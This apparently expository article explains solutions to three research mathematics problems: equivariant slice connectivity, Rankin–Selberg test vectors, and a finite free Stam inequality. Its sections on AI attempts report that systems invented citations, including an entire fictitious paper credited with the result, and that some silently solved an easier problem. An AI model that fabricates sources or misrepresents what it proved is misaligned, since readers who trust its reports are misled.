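For each subgroup H, let χ(H) be the smallest subgroup with an arrow to H. A smallest one always exists. If K → H and K′ → H, then restricting the first arrow to K′ gives K ∩ K′ → K′, and composing this with the second gives K ∩ K′ → H. So the intersection of all subgroups with an arrow to H also has an arrow to H. The index [H:χ(H)], the number of cosets of χ(H) in H, is the size of the largest admissible orbit.

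The theorem holds for every n ≥ 0. A G-spectrum E is O-slice n-connective exactly when, for every subgroup H of G,

[H:χ(H)] × (connectivity of Φ^H(E)) ≥ n.

In the complete system, χ(H) is always the trivial subgroup, so the index is |H| and the formula becomes the one Hill and Yarnall proved. In the trivial system, χ(H) = H, so the index is 1.

The two-element group C₂ has only two transfer systems, the trivial one and the complete one. Take E = S^ρ, whose geometric fixed points are S² for the trivial subgroup and S¹ for C₂. In the trivial system the products are 1 × 2 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1, and the smaller is 1, so S^ρ is O-slice 1-connective but not 2-connective. In the complete system the products are 1 × 2 = 2 and 2 × 1 = 2, so S^ρ is O-slice 2-connective. This fits the definition, because the orbit of two points that C₂ swaps is admissible in the complete system and S^ρ is its sphere.

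**The cyclic group of order four.** C₄ has one subgroup of order two, C₂, and the trivial subgroup e. It is the smallest cyclic group with intermediate cases. Its regular representation sphere has geometric fixed points S⁴, S² and S¹ for e, C₂ and C₄ respectively. The theorem gives these values:

| Arrows between different subgroups | [C₂:χ(C₂)] | [C₄:χ(C₄)] | O-slice connectivity of S^ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
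| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| e → C₂ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C₂ → C₄ | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| e → C₂ and e → C₄ | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The last two systems describe different multiplications but give the same filtration, because the filtration depends on O only through the indices. More generally, for any group G, if e → G then restriction gives e → H for every subgroup H, so the result is the regular slice filtration even if other arrows are missing. Regular representations alone would not cover the third system, since e has no arrow to C₂ or C₄.

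### Both directions of the proof

Suppose first that E is O-slice n-connective. Restricting to a subgroup preserves this property, so it is enough to prove the inequality for H = G. Geometric fixed points respect gluing, so it is enough to check the building blocks. Those induced from smaller subgroups have trivial geometric fixed points for G, which leaves only S^T for an admissible G-set T with at least n elements. A vector is fixed by G exactly when its coordinates are constant on each orbit, so Φ^G(S^T) is a sphere whose dimension is the number of orbits. No orbit has more than [G:χ(G)] elements, so the number of orbits times [G:χ(G)] is at least |T|, which is at least n.

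For the converse, Blumberg and his co-workers follow Hill and Yarnall in using isotropy separation. This technique breaks E into two pieces:

1. One piece is assembled from the restrictions of E to proper subgroups of G. These restrictions satisfy the inequalities for their own subgroups. By induction on subgroups, starting from the trivial group, where the theorem is just the definition of ordinary connectivity, this piece is O-slice n-connective.
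2. The other piece is "geometric", meaning that its geometric fixed points vanish for every proper subgroup. For G they are the same as those of E.

The second piece splits further into layers, one for each of its homotopy groups. For a layer in dimension k, the inclusion of the fixed points of S^T into S^T becomes an equivalence after multiplication by the layer's coefficients. One can therefore replace S^k by S^T for any T with k orbits. The best choice is k copies of G/χ(G), which has k[G:χ(G)] elements, so the layer is O-slice connective up to that number. By the hypothesis on E, k[G:χ(G)] is at least n for every layer that occurs. Both pieces are therefore O-slice n-connective, and gluing them back together preserves this property.

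A general theorem of Wilson gives a shorter proof. It applies to filtrations that are compatible with restricting to subgroups and inducing up from them. Such a filtration matches a rule of the form "Φ^H(E) is at least ν(n,H)-connective for every H" if its members satisfy the rule and their geometric fixed points generate all the spectra that the rule allows. Here ν(n,H) is n/[H:χ(H)], rounded up. The first half of Blumberg's proof shows that the members satisfy the rule. The second condition follows from the sphere of m copies of H/χ(H), where m = ν(n,H). When induced up to G, this sphere has copies of S^m as its geometric fixed points for H, and these generate all m-connective spectra. So once someone has chosen the definition and found χ, little of the proof is new.

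### The larger work

The solution is an excerpt from "Generalized equivariant slice categories" by Blumberg, Hill and Lawson. They do not appear to have posted the full paper by early December 2026, and they do not explain in the excerpt what they plan to do with the theorem.

Hill and Yarnall wrote that the intermediate filtrations are useful for analysing the topological André–Quillen homology of algebras over any N∞ operad. This invariant describes how a ring spectrum is made from generators and relations. The new definition suits that purpose because a product of copies of S¹ indexed by an admissible set of n elements is automatically O-slice n-connective. The filtration thus tracks the number of factors in a product, using only the products that the operad permits.

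*Slice spectral sequences through synthetic spectra* (2025) also uses both transfer systems and slices. It studies how the ordinary slice filtration interacts with multiplication, using an N∞ operad with all the norms except those that start from the trivial subgroup.

### How AI systems handled the definition and the proof

When a question includes a definition, a correct proof may still concern the wrong object. Blumberg judged that the best answers from Gemini and ChatGPT in the organisers' tests both stated the definition and the theorem essentially correctly. In *A First Proof Sprint*, Corneli (2026) reports that a group of AI agents working under human supervision settled on a narrower definition, in which the transfer system selects a family of subgroups. Their theorem covers only spectra concentrated on that family, and they left open the extension to full systems of admissible sets.

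The proofs in the organisers' tests were weaker than the statements. Like the human proof, they followed the outline of Hill and Yarnall's paper, but they sketched or slightly garbled some details. Gemini only sketched why the inequalities are sufficient, and ChatGPT used "geometric objects" without defining them.

ChatGPT also claimed to work in the "O-stable category". *Structural Properties of Equivariant Spectra with Incomplete Transfers* (Smith, 2021) studies categories of this kind, whose spectra have only some of the usual transfers, the additive counterparts of norms. Blumberg, Hill and Lawson stay in the usual category of G-spectra and use O to restrict only the building blocks. ChatGPT did little to address what the change of category required, and its later statements lacked necessary hypotheses.

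Other runs were worse, and some made seriously false statements, for example about which spectra the tom Dieck splitting applies to. That theorem decomposes the fixed points of spectra that come from spaces, and it does not hold for G-spectra in general. Several runs cited nonexistent lemmas from Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel's paper. In one case the system invented an entire paper and credited it with the result, so a reader who trusted the citation would have concluded that the problem was already solved. If such a paper had existed without the authors' knowledge, it would have disqualified the question under the organisers' first condition.

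## Question 2: one test function for many representations of a matrix group (Paul Nelson)

L-functions are infinite series that encode information about prime numbers and related objects. The simplest is the Riemann zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Number theorists often study L-functions through integrals, but such an integral is useful only if it is nonzero. Paul Nelson of Aarhus University asked whether a single function can make the integral nonzero for infinitely many representations at once. It can, and Nelson's proof gives a formula for the function. The earlier *Test vectors for Rankin-Selberg L-functions* (Booker, Krishnamurthy and Lee, 2019) uses an average over many functions instead.

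### p-adic numbers, Whittaker functions and conductors

Question 2 concerns matrices over a non-archimedean local field F. The main examples are the fields of p-adic numbers, one for each prime p. In the 5-adic numbers, size depends on divisibility by 5, so |5| = 1/5, |1/5| = 5 and |2| = 1. A 5-adic number has a base-5 expansion with finitely many digits after the point and possibly infinitely many before it. It is an integer if it has no digits after the point. An integer whose last digit is not zero is a unit, meaning its inverse is also an integer.

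GL_n(F) is the group of invertible n × n matrices with entries in F. A representation is irreducible if it contains no smaller nonzero one. To turn representations into spaces of functions, number theorists fix a function ψ from F to the complex numbers of absolute value 1, with ψ(x + y) = ψ(x)ψ(y). They choose ψ to equal 1 everywhere on the integers of F, but not everywhere on any larger fractional ideal. For the 5-adic numbers, one can take ψ(x) = e^(2πi{x}), where {x} is the part of the 5-adic expansion of x after the point.

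Let N_n be the group of upper-triangular matrices with ones on the diagonal. For u in N_n, write ψ(u) for the value of ψ at the sum of the entries just above the diagonal. A Whittaker function is a function V on GL_n(F) with V(ug) = ψ(u)V(g) for every u in N_n. A representation is generic if it can be realised as a space of such functions, on which a matrix h acts by turning V(g) into V(gh). This space is called the representation's Whittaker model, and it is unique when the representation is irreducible. When n = 1, there is nothing above the diagonal, and the model consists of the multiples of a character χ, a function with χ(xy) = χ(x)χ(y).

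The conductor measures how complicated a representation is. For an ideal q of the integers, K₁(q) is the group of integer matrices with unit determinant whose last row is (0, …, 0, 1) modulo q. The conductor of a representation π is the largest q for which some nonzero V in the model is unchanged by K₁(q). This V is unique up to scaling, and the newvector is the one with V(1) = 1. If the conductor is the whole ring of integers, π is unramified, and otherwise it is ramified.

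### Rankin–Selberg integrals

An automorphic form is a function with many arithmetic symmetries, defined on a matrix group. Modular forms are the best-known examples for 2 × 2 matrices. Each automorphic form relevant here gives, for every prime p, a generic representation of GL_n over the p-adic numbers.

A pair of forms, one on GL_(n+1) and one on GL_n, has an L-function of its own. To reach it, one restricts the larger form to GL_n, multiplies it by the smaller form and integrates. The result is the L-function times some correction factors, which come from local integrals of the form

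∫ W(diag(g,1)) V(g) |det g|^(s−1/2) dg.

W is in the Whittaker model of a representation Π of GL_(n+1)(F), V is in the Whittaker model of a representation π of GL_n(F), and diag(g,1) is the larger matrix with g in its upper-left corner. The model for Π uses ψ⁻¹ and the model for π uses ψ, so the product does not change when g is multiplied on the left by an element of N_n. The integral therefore runs over GL_n(F) modulo N_n.

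If a local integral is zero, the identity reduces to 0 = 0. A test vector is a choice of W and V for which the integral is nonzero. Booker and colleagues use the term more strictly, for pairs whose integral equals the local factor of the L-function.

### The order of the choices

In question 2, we are given Π and must choose W before knowing π. Let π be any generic irreducible representation of GL_n(F), with conductor q, and let Q generate the inverse ideal q⁻¹, so that |Q| grows as π becomes more complicated. Let u_Q be the identity matrix of size n + 1 with an extra entry Q in row n and column n + 1. The question is whether W can be chosen so that, for every such π, some V makes the integral of W(diag(g,1)u_Q)V(g)|det g|^(s−1/2) finite and nonzero for all complex s. V may depend on π in any way, but the translation by u_Q depends only on the conductor of π.

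If W could depend on π, the problem would have an easy, well-known solution. Any V in the model of π with V(1) ≠ 0 is left unchanged by some group U of matrices close to the identity. One can choose W so that its translate by u_Q, restricted to GL_n(F), vanishes outside N_nU and equals 1 on U. The integral is then V(1) times a positive volume for every s. But U has to shrink as the conductor of π grows, so no single W of this kind works for all π.

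The translation is also necessary. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Rankin–Selberg integrals of opposite conductor-one newforms*, give a short argument for the case where W and V are the newvectors of Π and π. The group GL_n(o) of integer matrices with unit determinant leaves the newvector of Π unchanged. The integral therefore depends only on the part of π that GL_n(o) leaves unchanged, and a ramified π has no such part, so the integral is zero. The same argument rules out every fixed W, because each W is unchanged by some small group, and representations of large enough conductor contain no nonzero vector that this group leaves unchanged.

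### Nelson's W and the case n = 1

On GL_n(F), Nelson's function W₀ equals ψ(u)⁻¹ at a product uk with u in N_n and k in GL_n(o), and it is zero at every other matrix. By a theorem of Joseph Bernstein, this function extends to a member of the Whittaker model of Π. The values on GL_n(F) do not depend on Π.

Translating W₀ by u_Q multiplies its value at g by ψ(−Qg_nn), where g_nn is the bottom-right entry of g. The Rankin–Selberg integral becomes

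∫ V(k) ψ(−Qk_nn) dk, taken over k in GL_n(o).

The determinant of k has absolute value 1, so the integral no longer depends on s. It is finite because GL_n(o) is compact. The remaining task is to find a V that makes it nonzero. Nelson takes the newvector V₀ of π and sets V(g) = V₀(gd_Q), where d_Q is the diagonal matrix with entries 1, …, 1, Q.

**The 5-adic example.** Let n = 1 and let F be the 5-adic numbers. Take the character χ with χ(5) = 1 whose value at a unit is 1 if the last digit is 1 or 4 and −1 if it is 2 or 3. This is the quadratic character mod 5, since 1 and 4 are the nonzero squares mod 5. Its conductor is the ideal of multiples of 5, so we can take Q = 1/5. The units split into four classes of equal volume according to their last digit, and the integral is

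(e^(−2πi/5) − e^(−4πi/5) − e^(−6πi/5) + e^(−8πi/5))/4 = √5/4 ≈ 0.56.

This is a Gauss sum, divided by the number of classes. Without the translation, the four terms would be 1, −1, −1 and 1, which add up to zero. The size of Q has to match the conductor, since Q = 1/25 also gives zero.

### The proof for general n

For larger n the integrand oscillates in a more complicated way, and it is no longer obvious that the integral survives. Nelson evaluates it with an integral that Roger Godement and Hervé Jacquet introduced in 1972:

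Z(φ, f, s) = ∫ φ(g) f(g) |det g|^((n−1)/2+s) dg, taken over all of GL_n(F).

The function f comes from π, and φ is defined on all n × n matrices, including those with no inverse. Godement and Jacquet proved a functional equation: replacing φ by its Fourier transform, f(g) by f(g⁻¹) and s by 1 − s multiplies the integral by a known factor. They stated it for the case where f is a matrix coefficient, but Nelson notes that it also holds when f is a Whittaker function.

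Substituting g = kd_Q turns the integral over GL_n(o) into one of this type. The new integrand is V₀(g)φ(g), where φ(g) is ψ(−g_nn) if gd_Q⁻¹ has integer entries and 0 otherwise, and only matrices with |det g| = |Q| count. The Fourier transform of φ turns out to be very simple. It equals |Q|ⁿ on the integer matrices whose last row is (0, …, 0, 1) up to multiples of q, and it is zero elsewhere. Those with unit determinant are exactly the members of K₁(q). After the functional equation, therefore, the oscillation is gone and what remains is

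|Q|ⁿ ∫ V₀(g⁻¹) dg, taken over K₁(q).

The newvector equals 1 throughout K₁(q), so this is |Q|ⁿ times the volume of K₁(q), which is positive.

The functional equation by itself mixes matrices of every determinant. To isolate the right ones, Nelson combines the equation at different values of s, using weights built from the L-function of π and its ε-factor. The ε-factor appears in the functional equation and also determines |Q|. On the original side, the weight vanishes when |det g| is below |Q| and φ vanishes when |det g| is above |Q|, so only matrices with |det g| = |Q| contribute. On the other side, only matrices with |det g| = 1 contribute, for the same reason.

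The Rankin–Selberg integral equals c|Q|^(−n/2), where c is |Q|ⁿ times the volume of K₁(q), divided by the ε-factor at 1/2. If π is unitary, this ε-factor has absolute value 1. In the 5-adic example, |Q| = 5, and K₁(q) consists of the units with last digit 1, which have volume 1/4. The formula gives 5 × 1/4 × 1/√5 = √5/4, which agrees with the direct calculation. Over the p-adic numbers, |c| is 1/(1 − p^(−n)) for every ramified unitary π, so it lies between 1 and 2.

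One lemma in the published proof assumes that π is unitary, although the theorem covers all generic irreducible representations. The assumption is easy to remove. The weights cancel the poles of the Godement–Jacquet integral, so one can move the line of integration in s to a region where the integral converges.

### From many translates to one

The case n = 1 was known long before the question was posed. It follows from standard facts about Gauss sums. Abouzaid and colleagues trace its use to Peter Sarnak's 1985 paper on fourth moments of zeta functions attached to Grössencharakteren (characters of number fields) and Philippe Michel and Akshay Venkatesh's 2010 paper on the subconvexity problem for GL₂.

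For general n, Booker and colleagues also start from newvectors and translate W by matrices with entries above the diagonal, but they fill a column with n entries instead of one. The last entry depends on how scalar matrices act on π. The other n − 1 entries run over all the residue classes of q⁻¹ modulo the integers, and they replace W with the average of the |Q|^(n−1) translates. If |Q| = 25, there are 25 translates when n = 2 and 625 when n = 3.

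The averaging cancels every contribution to the integral except those from matrices k whose last row is a multiple of (0, …, 0, 1) modulo q. These matrices only multiply the newvector of π by a simple factor, so the calculation reduces to a one-variable Gauss sum and a known series. When n = 1, there is nothing to average over, and only one translate remains.

Their result is stronger than Nelson's in some ways. It works for GL_n and GL_m for any m < n, and the integral equals an explicit "naive" L-factor, which is often the true L-factor. But an L-factor can have poles, whereas Nelson's integral is finite for every s.

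Other explicit test vectors have appeared since First Proof. Liu and Zhang use the average to study certain pairs of representations with the smallest nontrivial conductor. They reverse the order of the coordinates in both newvectors and find that the integral is then a nonzero multiple of the L-factor. *Parahoric Spherical Whittaker Functions* (2026) gives exact test vectors for more pairs.

### What one translate gains

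Much of the interest in these integrals comes from the size of L-functions at s = 1/2. Number theorists compare this central value with the conductor C of the L-function, which combines the conductors at all the primes with a similar quantity for the real numbers. General arguments give a bound of roughly C^(1/4). A bound with a smaller exponent is called subconvex. The strongest possible form, the Lindelöf hypothesis, would allow any positive exponent.

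Progress can be numerically small. *Spectral aspect subconvex bounds for Uₙ₊₁ × Uₙ* (Nelson, 2020) proves a bound of C^(1/4−δ) for pairs of representations of unitary groups, under some local conditions. Here δ can be any number below 1/(16n⁵ + 56n⁴ + 84n³ + 72n² + 28n), which is 1/256 when n = 1. Aarhus University's *Paul Nelson receives a Clay Research Award* credits Nelson with the first subconvex bounds for a large class of L-functions, including all the standard ones of GL_n.

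His lemma would help with families in which the conductor grows at a prime. One translates a single automorphic form on GL_(n+1) by u_Q and restricts it to GL_n. The restricted function is a combination of automorphic forms on GL_n, with coefficients equal to central L-values multiplied by local integrals. The squares of these coefficients sum to the integral of the restricted function's square. The average size of many L-values can therefore be studied through one function, and in particular through how evenly the translated copy of GL_n spreads through the larger space.

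This argument squares a single function, so it needs the same W for the whole family. It also helps that the local integral has the same absolute value for every ramified unitary π of conductor q. An average over N translates could also be used for the whole family, but its square would have N² terms, most of them products of two different translates.

Blomer (2011), in *Period integrals and Rankin-Selberg L-functions on GL(n)*, had used integrals of automorphic forms in this way to bound second moments, or mean squares, of L-values. Dobrowolski, Jana and Nunes (2026), in *Regularized spectral expansion of a Rankin–Selberg period and moments*, obtain a precise second moment for pairs of representations of GL_n, one fixed and the other varying over a family with bounded conductor. They take their viewpoint from Michel and Venkatesh and choose test vectors that pick out the family. For n >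 2, the family is so large that this precise average gives no subconvex bound for an individual L-value.

A much stronger result is now known for the simplest L-functions. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a full set of computer checks found no errors. The theorem implies the Lindelöf hypothesis for these functions. It does not extend to Rankin–Selberg L-functions of larger matrix groups, and even a Riemann hypothesis for those would not give precise moments.

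### The work with Subhajit Jana

Nelson plans to publish a more precise form of the lemma in joint work with Subhajit Jana of Queen Mary University of London. They do not appear to have posted it by early December 2026. Their earlier paper *Analytic newvectors for GL_n(ℝ)* (2019) develops a counterpart of newvectors over the real numbers, where there are no groups like K₁(q) and a vector can only be nearly unchanged. *Stationary phase analysis for analytic newvectors and application to subconvexity problems* (2025) applies these vectors to subconvexity.

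### How the AI systems went wrong

In some of the organisers' tests, the system let W depend on π and so solved the much easier problem. It acknowledged this in only some of those attempts.

ChatGPT 5.2 Pro made the best attempt and came much closer. It found a suitable W and reduced the question to the same integral over GL_n(o) that Nelson reached, so only the choice of V was left. It then tried to choose V to make the integrand constant wherever it was nonzero, which would have made the integral obviously nonzero, but no such V exists in general. In the 5-adic example, V has to be a multiple of χ, and the integrand takes four different values.

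Nelson traced the error to a claim about where V vanishes, which ChatGPT presented as a standard existence result for "Howe vectors". The claim cannot hold, because multiplying a matrix by a nonzero scalar multiplies the value of V by a nonzero number. If V is nonzero at one matrix, it is also nonzero at every nonzero multiple of that matrix, so the set where V is nonzero cannot be as small as ChatGPT needed. OpenAI made a separate attempt and at first believed its proof was right, but later withdrew that judgement.

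## Question 4: an inequality for combining the roots of polynomials (Nikhil Srivastava)

The sum of two independent random quantities is more spread out than either of them. Stam's inequality, from 1959, makes this precise. Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether the same inequality holds when polynomials take the place of random variables. It does if all their roots are real. Dimitri Shlyakhtenko, a specialist in free probability, had conjectured this about a decade earlier, so question 4 was a known conjecture, unlike most of the ten, which are technical steps towards something else.

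### Fisher information and Blachman's proof

Let X be a random variable with a smooth density ρ. Its score at x is ρ′(x)/ρ(x), the relative rate at which the density changes there. Its Fisher information I(X) is the average of the squared score. A narrow distribution has steep sides and so has high Fisher information. For a normal distribution, I(X) is 1 divided by the variance. Stam's inequality concerns independent X and Y:

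1/I(X + Y) ≥ 1/I(X) + 1/I(Y).

If X and Y are both normal, each side is the sum of the two variances, so the inequality is an equality.

Nelson Blachman gave a short proof in 1965, which Garza-Vargas, Srivastava and Stier used as their model in *Finite Free Information Inequalities* (2026). Let Z = X + Y. Blachman noticed that the score of Z at z is the average of X's score over all the ways X + Y can equal z, and also the average of Y's score over them. So for any numbers a and b, (a + b) times the score of Z at z is the conditional average, given Z = z, of a times X's score plus b times Y's score.

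The square of an average is at most the average of the squares. After squaring and averaging over z, the cross term disappears, because X and Y are independent and every score averages to zero. What remains is

(a + b)² I(Z) ≤ a² I(X) + b² I(Y).

Setting a = 1/I(X) and b = 1/I(Y) makes the right-hand side a + b, and dividing through gives Stam's inequality.

### From random matrices to polynomials

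Free probability is a version of probability theory for quantities that do not commute, such as matrices. If we rotate a large symmetric matrix B at random and add it to another large symmetric matrix A, we can nearly predict the distribution of the sum's eigenvalues from the eigenvalues of A and B. The rule for this is called free convolution. Dan Voiculescu developed free probability's theory of entropy and Fisher information in the 1990s, and in 1998 he proved a version of Stam's inequality for free convolution.

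Marcus, Spielman and Srivastava (2015), in *Finite free convolutions of polynomials*, worked with matrices of a fixed size n. The characteristic polynomial of a matrix is the polynomial whose roots are its eigenvalues. If A and B have characteristic polynomials p and q, one can average the characteristic polynomial of A + UBUᵀ over all rotations U. The result depends only on p and q. It is their finite free convolution, p ⊞ₙ q. If p has coefficients a₀, …, aₙ and q has coefficients b₀, …, bₙ, starting from the highest power and with a₀ = b₀ = 1, then the coefficient of xⁿ⁻ᵏ in p ⊞ₙ q is

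cₖ = the sum over i + j = k of aᵢbⱼ (n − i)!(n − j)! / (n!(n − k)!).

An equivalent description uses the roots directly. One would like to add the roots of p to the roots of q, but there is no natural way to pair them up. So, as Gribinski (2019), in *On a new simple discriminant inequality*, explains, one averages over all the pairings. For x² − 1 and x² − 4, one pairing gives the sums 3 and −3 and so the polynomial x² − 9. The other gives 1 and −1 and so x² − 1. Their average is x² − 5. (The published solution to question 4 omits the factor 1/n! from this average, which doesn't change the roots.)

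Joseph Walsh had already studied this convolution in 1922 and proved that if two polynomials have only real roots, so does their convolution. Averaging polynomials doesn't always keep the roots real: (x − 1)² and (x + 1)² average to x² + 1. The means and variances of the roots also add under the convolution, as they do for independent random variables. In the earlier example, the variances 1 and 4 add to 5. Mean and variance are the first two of a longer list of quantities that add in this way. Arizmendi and Perales (2016) defined these quantities in *Cumulants for finite free convolution* and showed that they approach their counterparts in free probability as n grows.

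The convolution came out of work on families of polynomials with interlacing roots. *Polynomial convolutions and (finite) free probability* (Marcus, 2021) describes it as a framework for understanding results on Ramanujan graphs, which are sparse but very well-connected networks. It also has a more classical use in representing differential operators. Convolving p with xⁿ − nαxⁿ⁻¹ gives p − αp′, and every differential operator that keeps real roots real is a convolution with some polynomial. An inequality about ⊞ₙ therefore also describes how such operators spread out the roots of a polynomial.

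### The inequality in degrees two and three

Let p have distinct real roots λ₁, …, λₙ. The score of λᵢ is the sum of 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) over the other roots λⱼ. If we imagine the roots as particles on a line that repel each other, the score is the net force on the particle at λᵢ. The finite free Fisher information Φₙ(p) is the sum of the squares of the scores. The cross terms cancel when we expand the squares, so Φₙ(p) is also twice the sum of 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ)² over all pairs of roots. It is large when roots are close together. If two roots coincide, Φₙ(p) is infinite and 1/Φₙ(p) counts as zero.

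Question 4 is whether all monic real-rooted polynomials of degree n (monic means that the leading coefficient is 1) satisfy

1/Φₙ(p ⊞ₙ q) ≥ 1/Φₙ(p) + 1/Φₙ(q).

For a quadratic, 1/Φ₂ is half the squared distance between the roots. It is 2 for x² − 1, 8 for x² − 4 and 10 for x² − 5, so the two sides of the inequality are equal (10 = 2 + 8), as they are for every pair of quadratics.

For cubics, the inequality can be strict. The polynomials x³ − x and (x − 1)²(x + 2) = x³ − 3x + 2 combine to x³ − 4x + 2. The roots of the first are −1, 0 and 1, with scores −3/2, 0 and 3/2, so Φ₃ = 9/2 and 1/Φ₃ is about 0.22. The second has a double root, so it adds 0 to the right-hand side, which is therefore about 0.22. The combined polynomial has 1/Φ₃ = 148/288, or about 0.51, more than twice as large.

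It is possible to settle all cubics by hand. Shifting the roots of a polynomial does not change its Fisher information, so we can assume that they add up to zero and write the polynomial as x³ − Px + Q. Then

1/Φ₃ = 2P/9 − (3/2)(Q/P)².

For cubics of this form, the convolution just adds the two values of P and the two values of Q. The terms 2P/9 cancel from the inequality, which leaves

((Q₁ + Q₂)/(P₁ + P₂))² ≤ (Q₁/P₁)² + (Q₂/P₂)².

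P is positive whenever the roots are real and not all equal. The fraction on the left is therefore a weighted average of Q₁/P₁ and Q₂/P₂, so its square is at most the sum of their squares, with equality only if Q₁ = Q₂ = 0.

From degree four onwards, the coefficients no longer simply add. The constant term of the combined quartic also includes a₂b₂/6, and the general case needs another idea.

### A conjecture from 2015

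Garza-Vargas and colleagues trace the inequality to a personal communication from Shlyakhtenko at a 2015 workshop in Berkeley, the year the paper on finite free convolution appeared. The problem therefore remained open for about ten years.

Gribinski published a related conjecture in 2019 about the discriminant of a polynomial, which is the product of the squared distances between its roots. The conjecture is that D(p ⊞ₙ q) ≥ D(p) + D(q), where D(p) is the discriminant of p raised to the power 2/(n(n − 1)). This is the polynomial version of the entropy power inequality, another classical result about sums of independent random variables. In the example with quadratics, it becomes 20 = 4 + 16. Gribinski reported that the conjecture seemed to hold in numerical tests but proved only a weaker result, that p ⊞ₙ q has a larger discriminant than p unless all the roots of q coincide.

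Garza-Vargas and colleagues proved both conjectures in their full paper, first submitted in February 2026. The Stam inequality is one of its main theorems. The paper's definition of Φₙ includes an extra constant that depends only on n, which does not change the inequality.

### How the proof replaces conditional averages

Blachman's argument relies on the joint distribution of X and Y, because it averages X's score over the cases in which X + Y = z. Two polynomials have no joint distribution, so Garza-Vargas and colleagues use a Jacobian matrix instead.

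Let α, β and γ be the lists of roots of p, q and p ⊞ₙ q, and assume for now that no list contains a repeated root. If the roots of p move with velocities u and the roots of q with velocities v, then the roots of p ⊞ₙ q move with velocities J(u, v), where J is the Jacobian matrix of the map from (α, β) to γ.

If q stays fixed, each output velocity is a weighted average of the velocities of p's roots, with nonnegative weights, so J can serve as a conditional average. But Garza-Vargas and colleagues found that this property gives only the weaker inequality Φₙ(p ⊞ₙ q) ≤ Φₙ(p). To get the full result, they had to study how the movements of the two sets of roots interact. The proof has three steps.

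**Scores as velocities.** The operator exp(−(t/2)d²/dx²) runs the heat equation backwards on a polynomial for a time t. As t increases from zero, each root has an initial velocity equal to its score. For example, the operator turns x² − 1 into x² − 1 − t. The positive root moves from 1 to √(1 + t), so its initial velocity is 1/2, which is the score of the root 1.

This flow is compatible with the convolution. Running it for time at on p and time bt on q, and then combining them, gives the same polynomial as running it for time (a + b)t on p ⊞ₙ q. Comparing the velocities at t = 0 gives

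J(a × scores of p, b × scores of q) = (a + b) × scores of p ⊞ₙ q.

This identity takes the place of Blachman's observation about conditional averages.

**A bound on the Jacobian.** Write ‖u‖² for the sum of the squares of the entries of u. The second step is to prove that

‖J(u, v)‖² ≤ ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²

whenever the entries of u add up to zero and so do those of v. Some such condition is necessary. If every root of p and q moves right at speed 1, every output root moves at speed 2, so the left-hand side is 4n and the right-hand side only 2n. Scores always satisfy the condition, because the term 1/(αᵢ − αⱼ) in one score cancels 1/(αⱼ − αᵢ) in another.

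To prove the bound, let the input roots move along straight lines with velocities u and v. Their means stay fixed. Since variances add under the convolution, the sum of the squares of the output roots differs from the corresponding sum for the input roots only by a constant. Differentiating twice with respect to time gives

‖J(u, v)‖² + (γ₁γ₁″ + … + γₙγₙ″) = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²,

where γᵢ″ is the acceleration of the i-th output root. It remains to show that the sum in brackets is not negative.

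Suppose the roots of x² − 1 move apart at speed 1 each while the roots of x² − 4 stay still. At time t, the output roots are ±√((1 + t)² + 4), and each starts at speed 1/√5. The right-hand side is 2, the squared output velocities add up to 0.4, and the accelerations account for the remaining 1.6.

The general argument uses hyperbolic polynomials. A polynomial in several variables whose terms all have the same degree is hyperbolic in a given direction if it is positive at the vector that gives the direction and has only real roots along every line in that direction. Viewed as a polynomial in x and all 2n input roots, p ⊞ₙ q is hyperbolic in the x direction by Walsh's theorem.

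Heinz Bauschke, Osman Güler, Adrian Lewis and Hristo Sendov proved in 2001 that the sum of the k largest roots of a hyperbolic polynomial is a convex function of the other variables. For example, the largest eigenvalue of the average of two symmetric matrices is at most the average of their largest eigenvalues. Here, if we number the output roots from largest to smallest, it follows that γ₁ + … + γₖ has a nonnegative second derivative when the input roots move in straight lines.

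The sum of all the output roots equals the sum of all the input roots, so its second derivative is zero. One can therefore rewrite γ₁γ₁″ + … + γₙγₙ″ as the sum over k < n of

(γₖ − γₖ₊₁) × (γ₁″ + … + γₖ″).

Neither factor is ever negative, which proves the bound.

**Blachman's ending.** Applying the bound to the identity from the first step gives

(a + b)² Φₙ(p ⊞ₙ q) ≤ a² Φₙ(p) + b² Φₙ(q).

This has the same form as Blachman's inequality, and setting a = 1/Φₙ(p) and b = 1/Φₙ(q) completes the proof in the same way. The proof deals with repeated roots by applying the operator (1 − ε d/dx)ⁿ, which separates them slightly, and then letting ε go to zero.

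### Later proofs and the equality cases

Garza-Vargas and colleagues expected that someone could find a proof using matrices alone. Hashemi and Hyun (2026) gave one in September in *When Finite Free Curves Split*. Their proof keeps the identity for scores but replaces the argument about accelerations.

When the input roots move in straight lines, the output polynomial depends only on x and the time t. By a theorem of William Helton and Victor Vinnikov on hyperbolic polynomials in three variables, there are symmetric matrices A and B such that the output roots at time t are the eigenvalues of A + tB. If we choose coordinates in which A is diagonal, the diagonal entries of B are the initial velocities of the output roots. The squares of all the entries of B add up to ‖u‖² + ‖v‖², again because variances add. So

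‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖J(u, v)‖² = the sum of the squares of the off-diagonal entries of B,

which cannot be negative. In the example with quadratics, the two off-diagonal entries both have absolute value 2/√5, and their squares add up to the same 1.6.

This formula also helps to show when the Stam inequality is an equality. If the off-diagonal entries are all zero, the output roots move in straight lines for all time. Hashemi and Hyun prove that, with the means fixed and no repeated input roots, this happens only if both sets of input roots stretch away from their centres at the same relative rate. When Stam's inequality is an equality, these velocities are multiples of the scores, so each root's score must be proportional to its distance from the mean. Only the Hermite polynomials, up to shifting and rescaling, have this property. They correspond to normal distributions, and the first few are x,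 x² − 1 and x³ − 3x. This fits the earlier calculations, since every quadratic with distinct roots is a shifted and rescaled x² − 1, and equality for cubics required Q = 0.

Garza-Vargas and colleagues independently found the same equality cases and added them to a revised version in July, after comments from referees. They also start from Helton and Vinnikov's theorem, but then use the curvature of the boundary of a cone associated with the hyperbolic polynomial. OpenAI had submitted a significantly different proof of the inequality itself in February, before the organisers released theirs.

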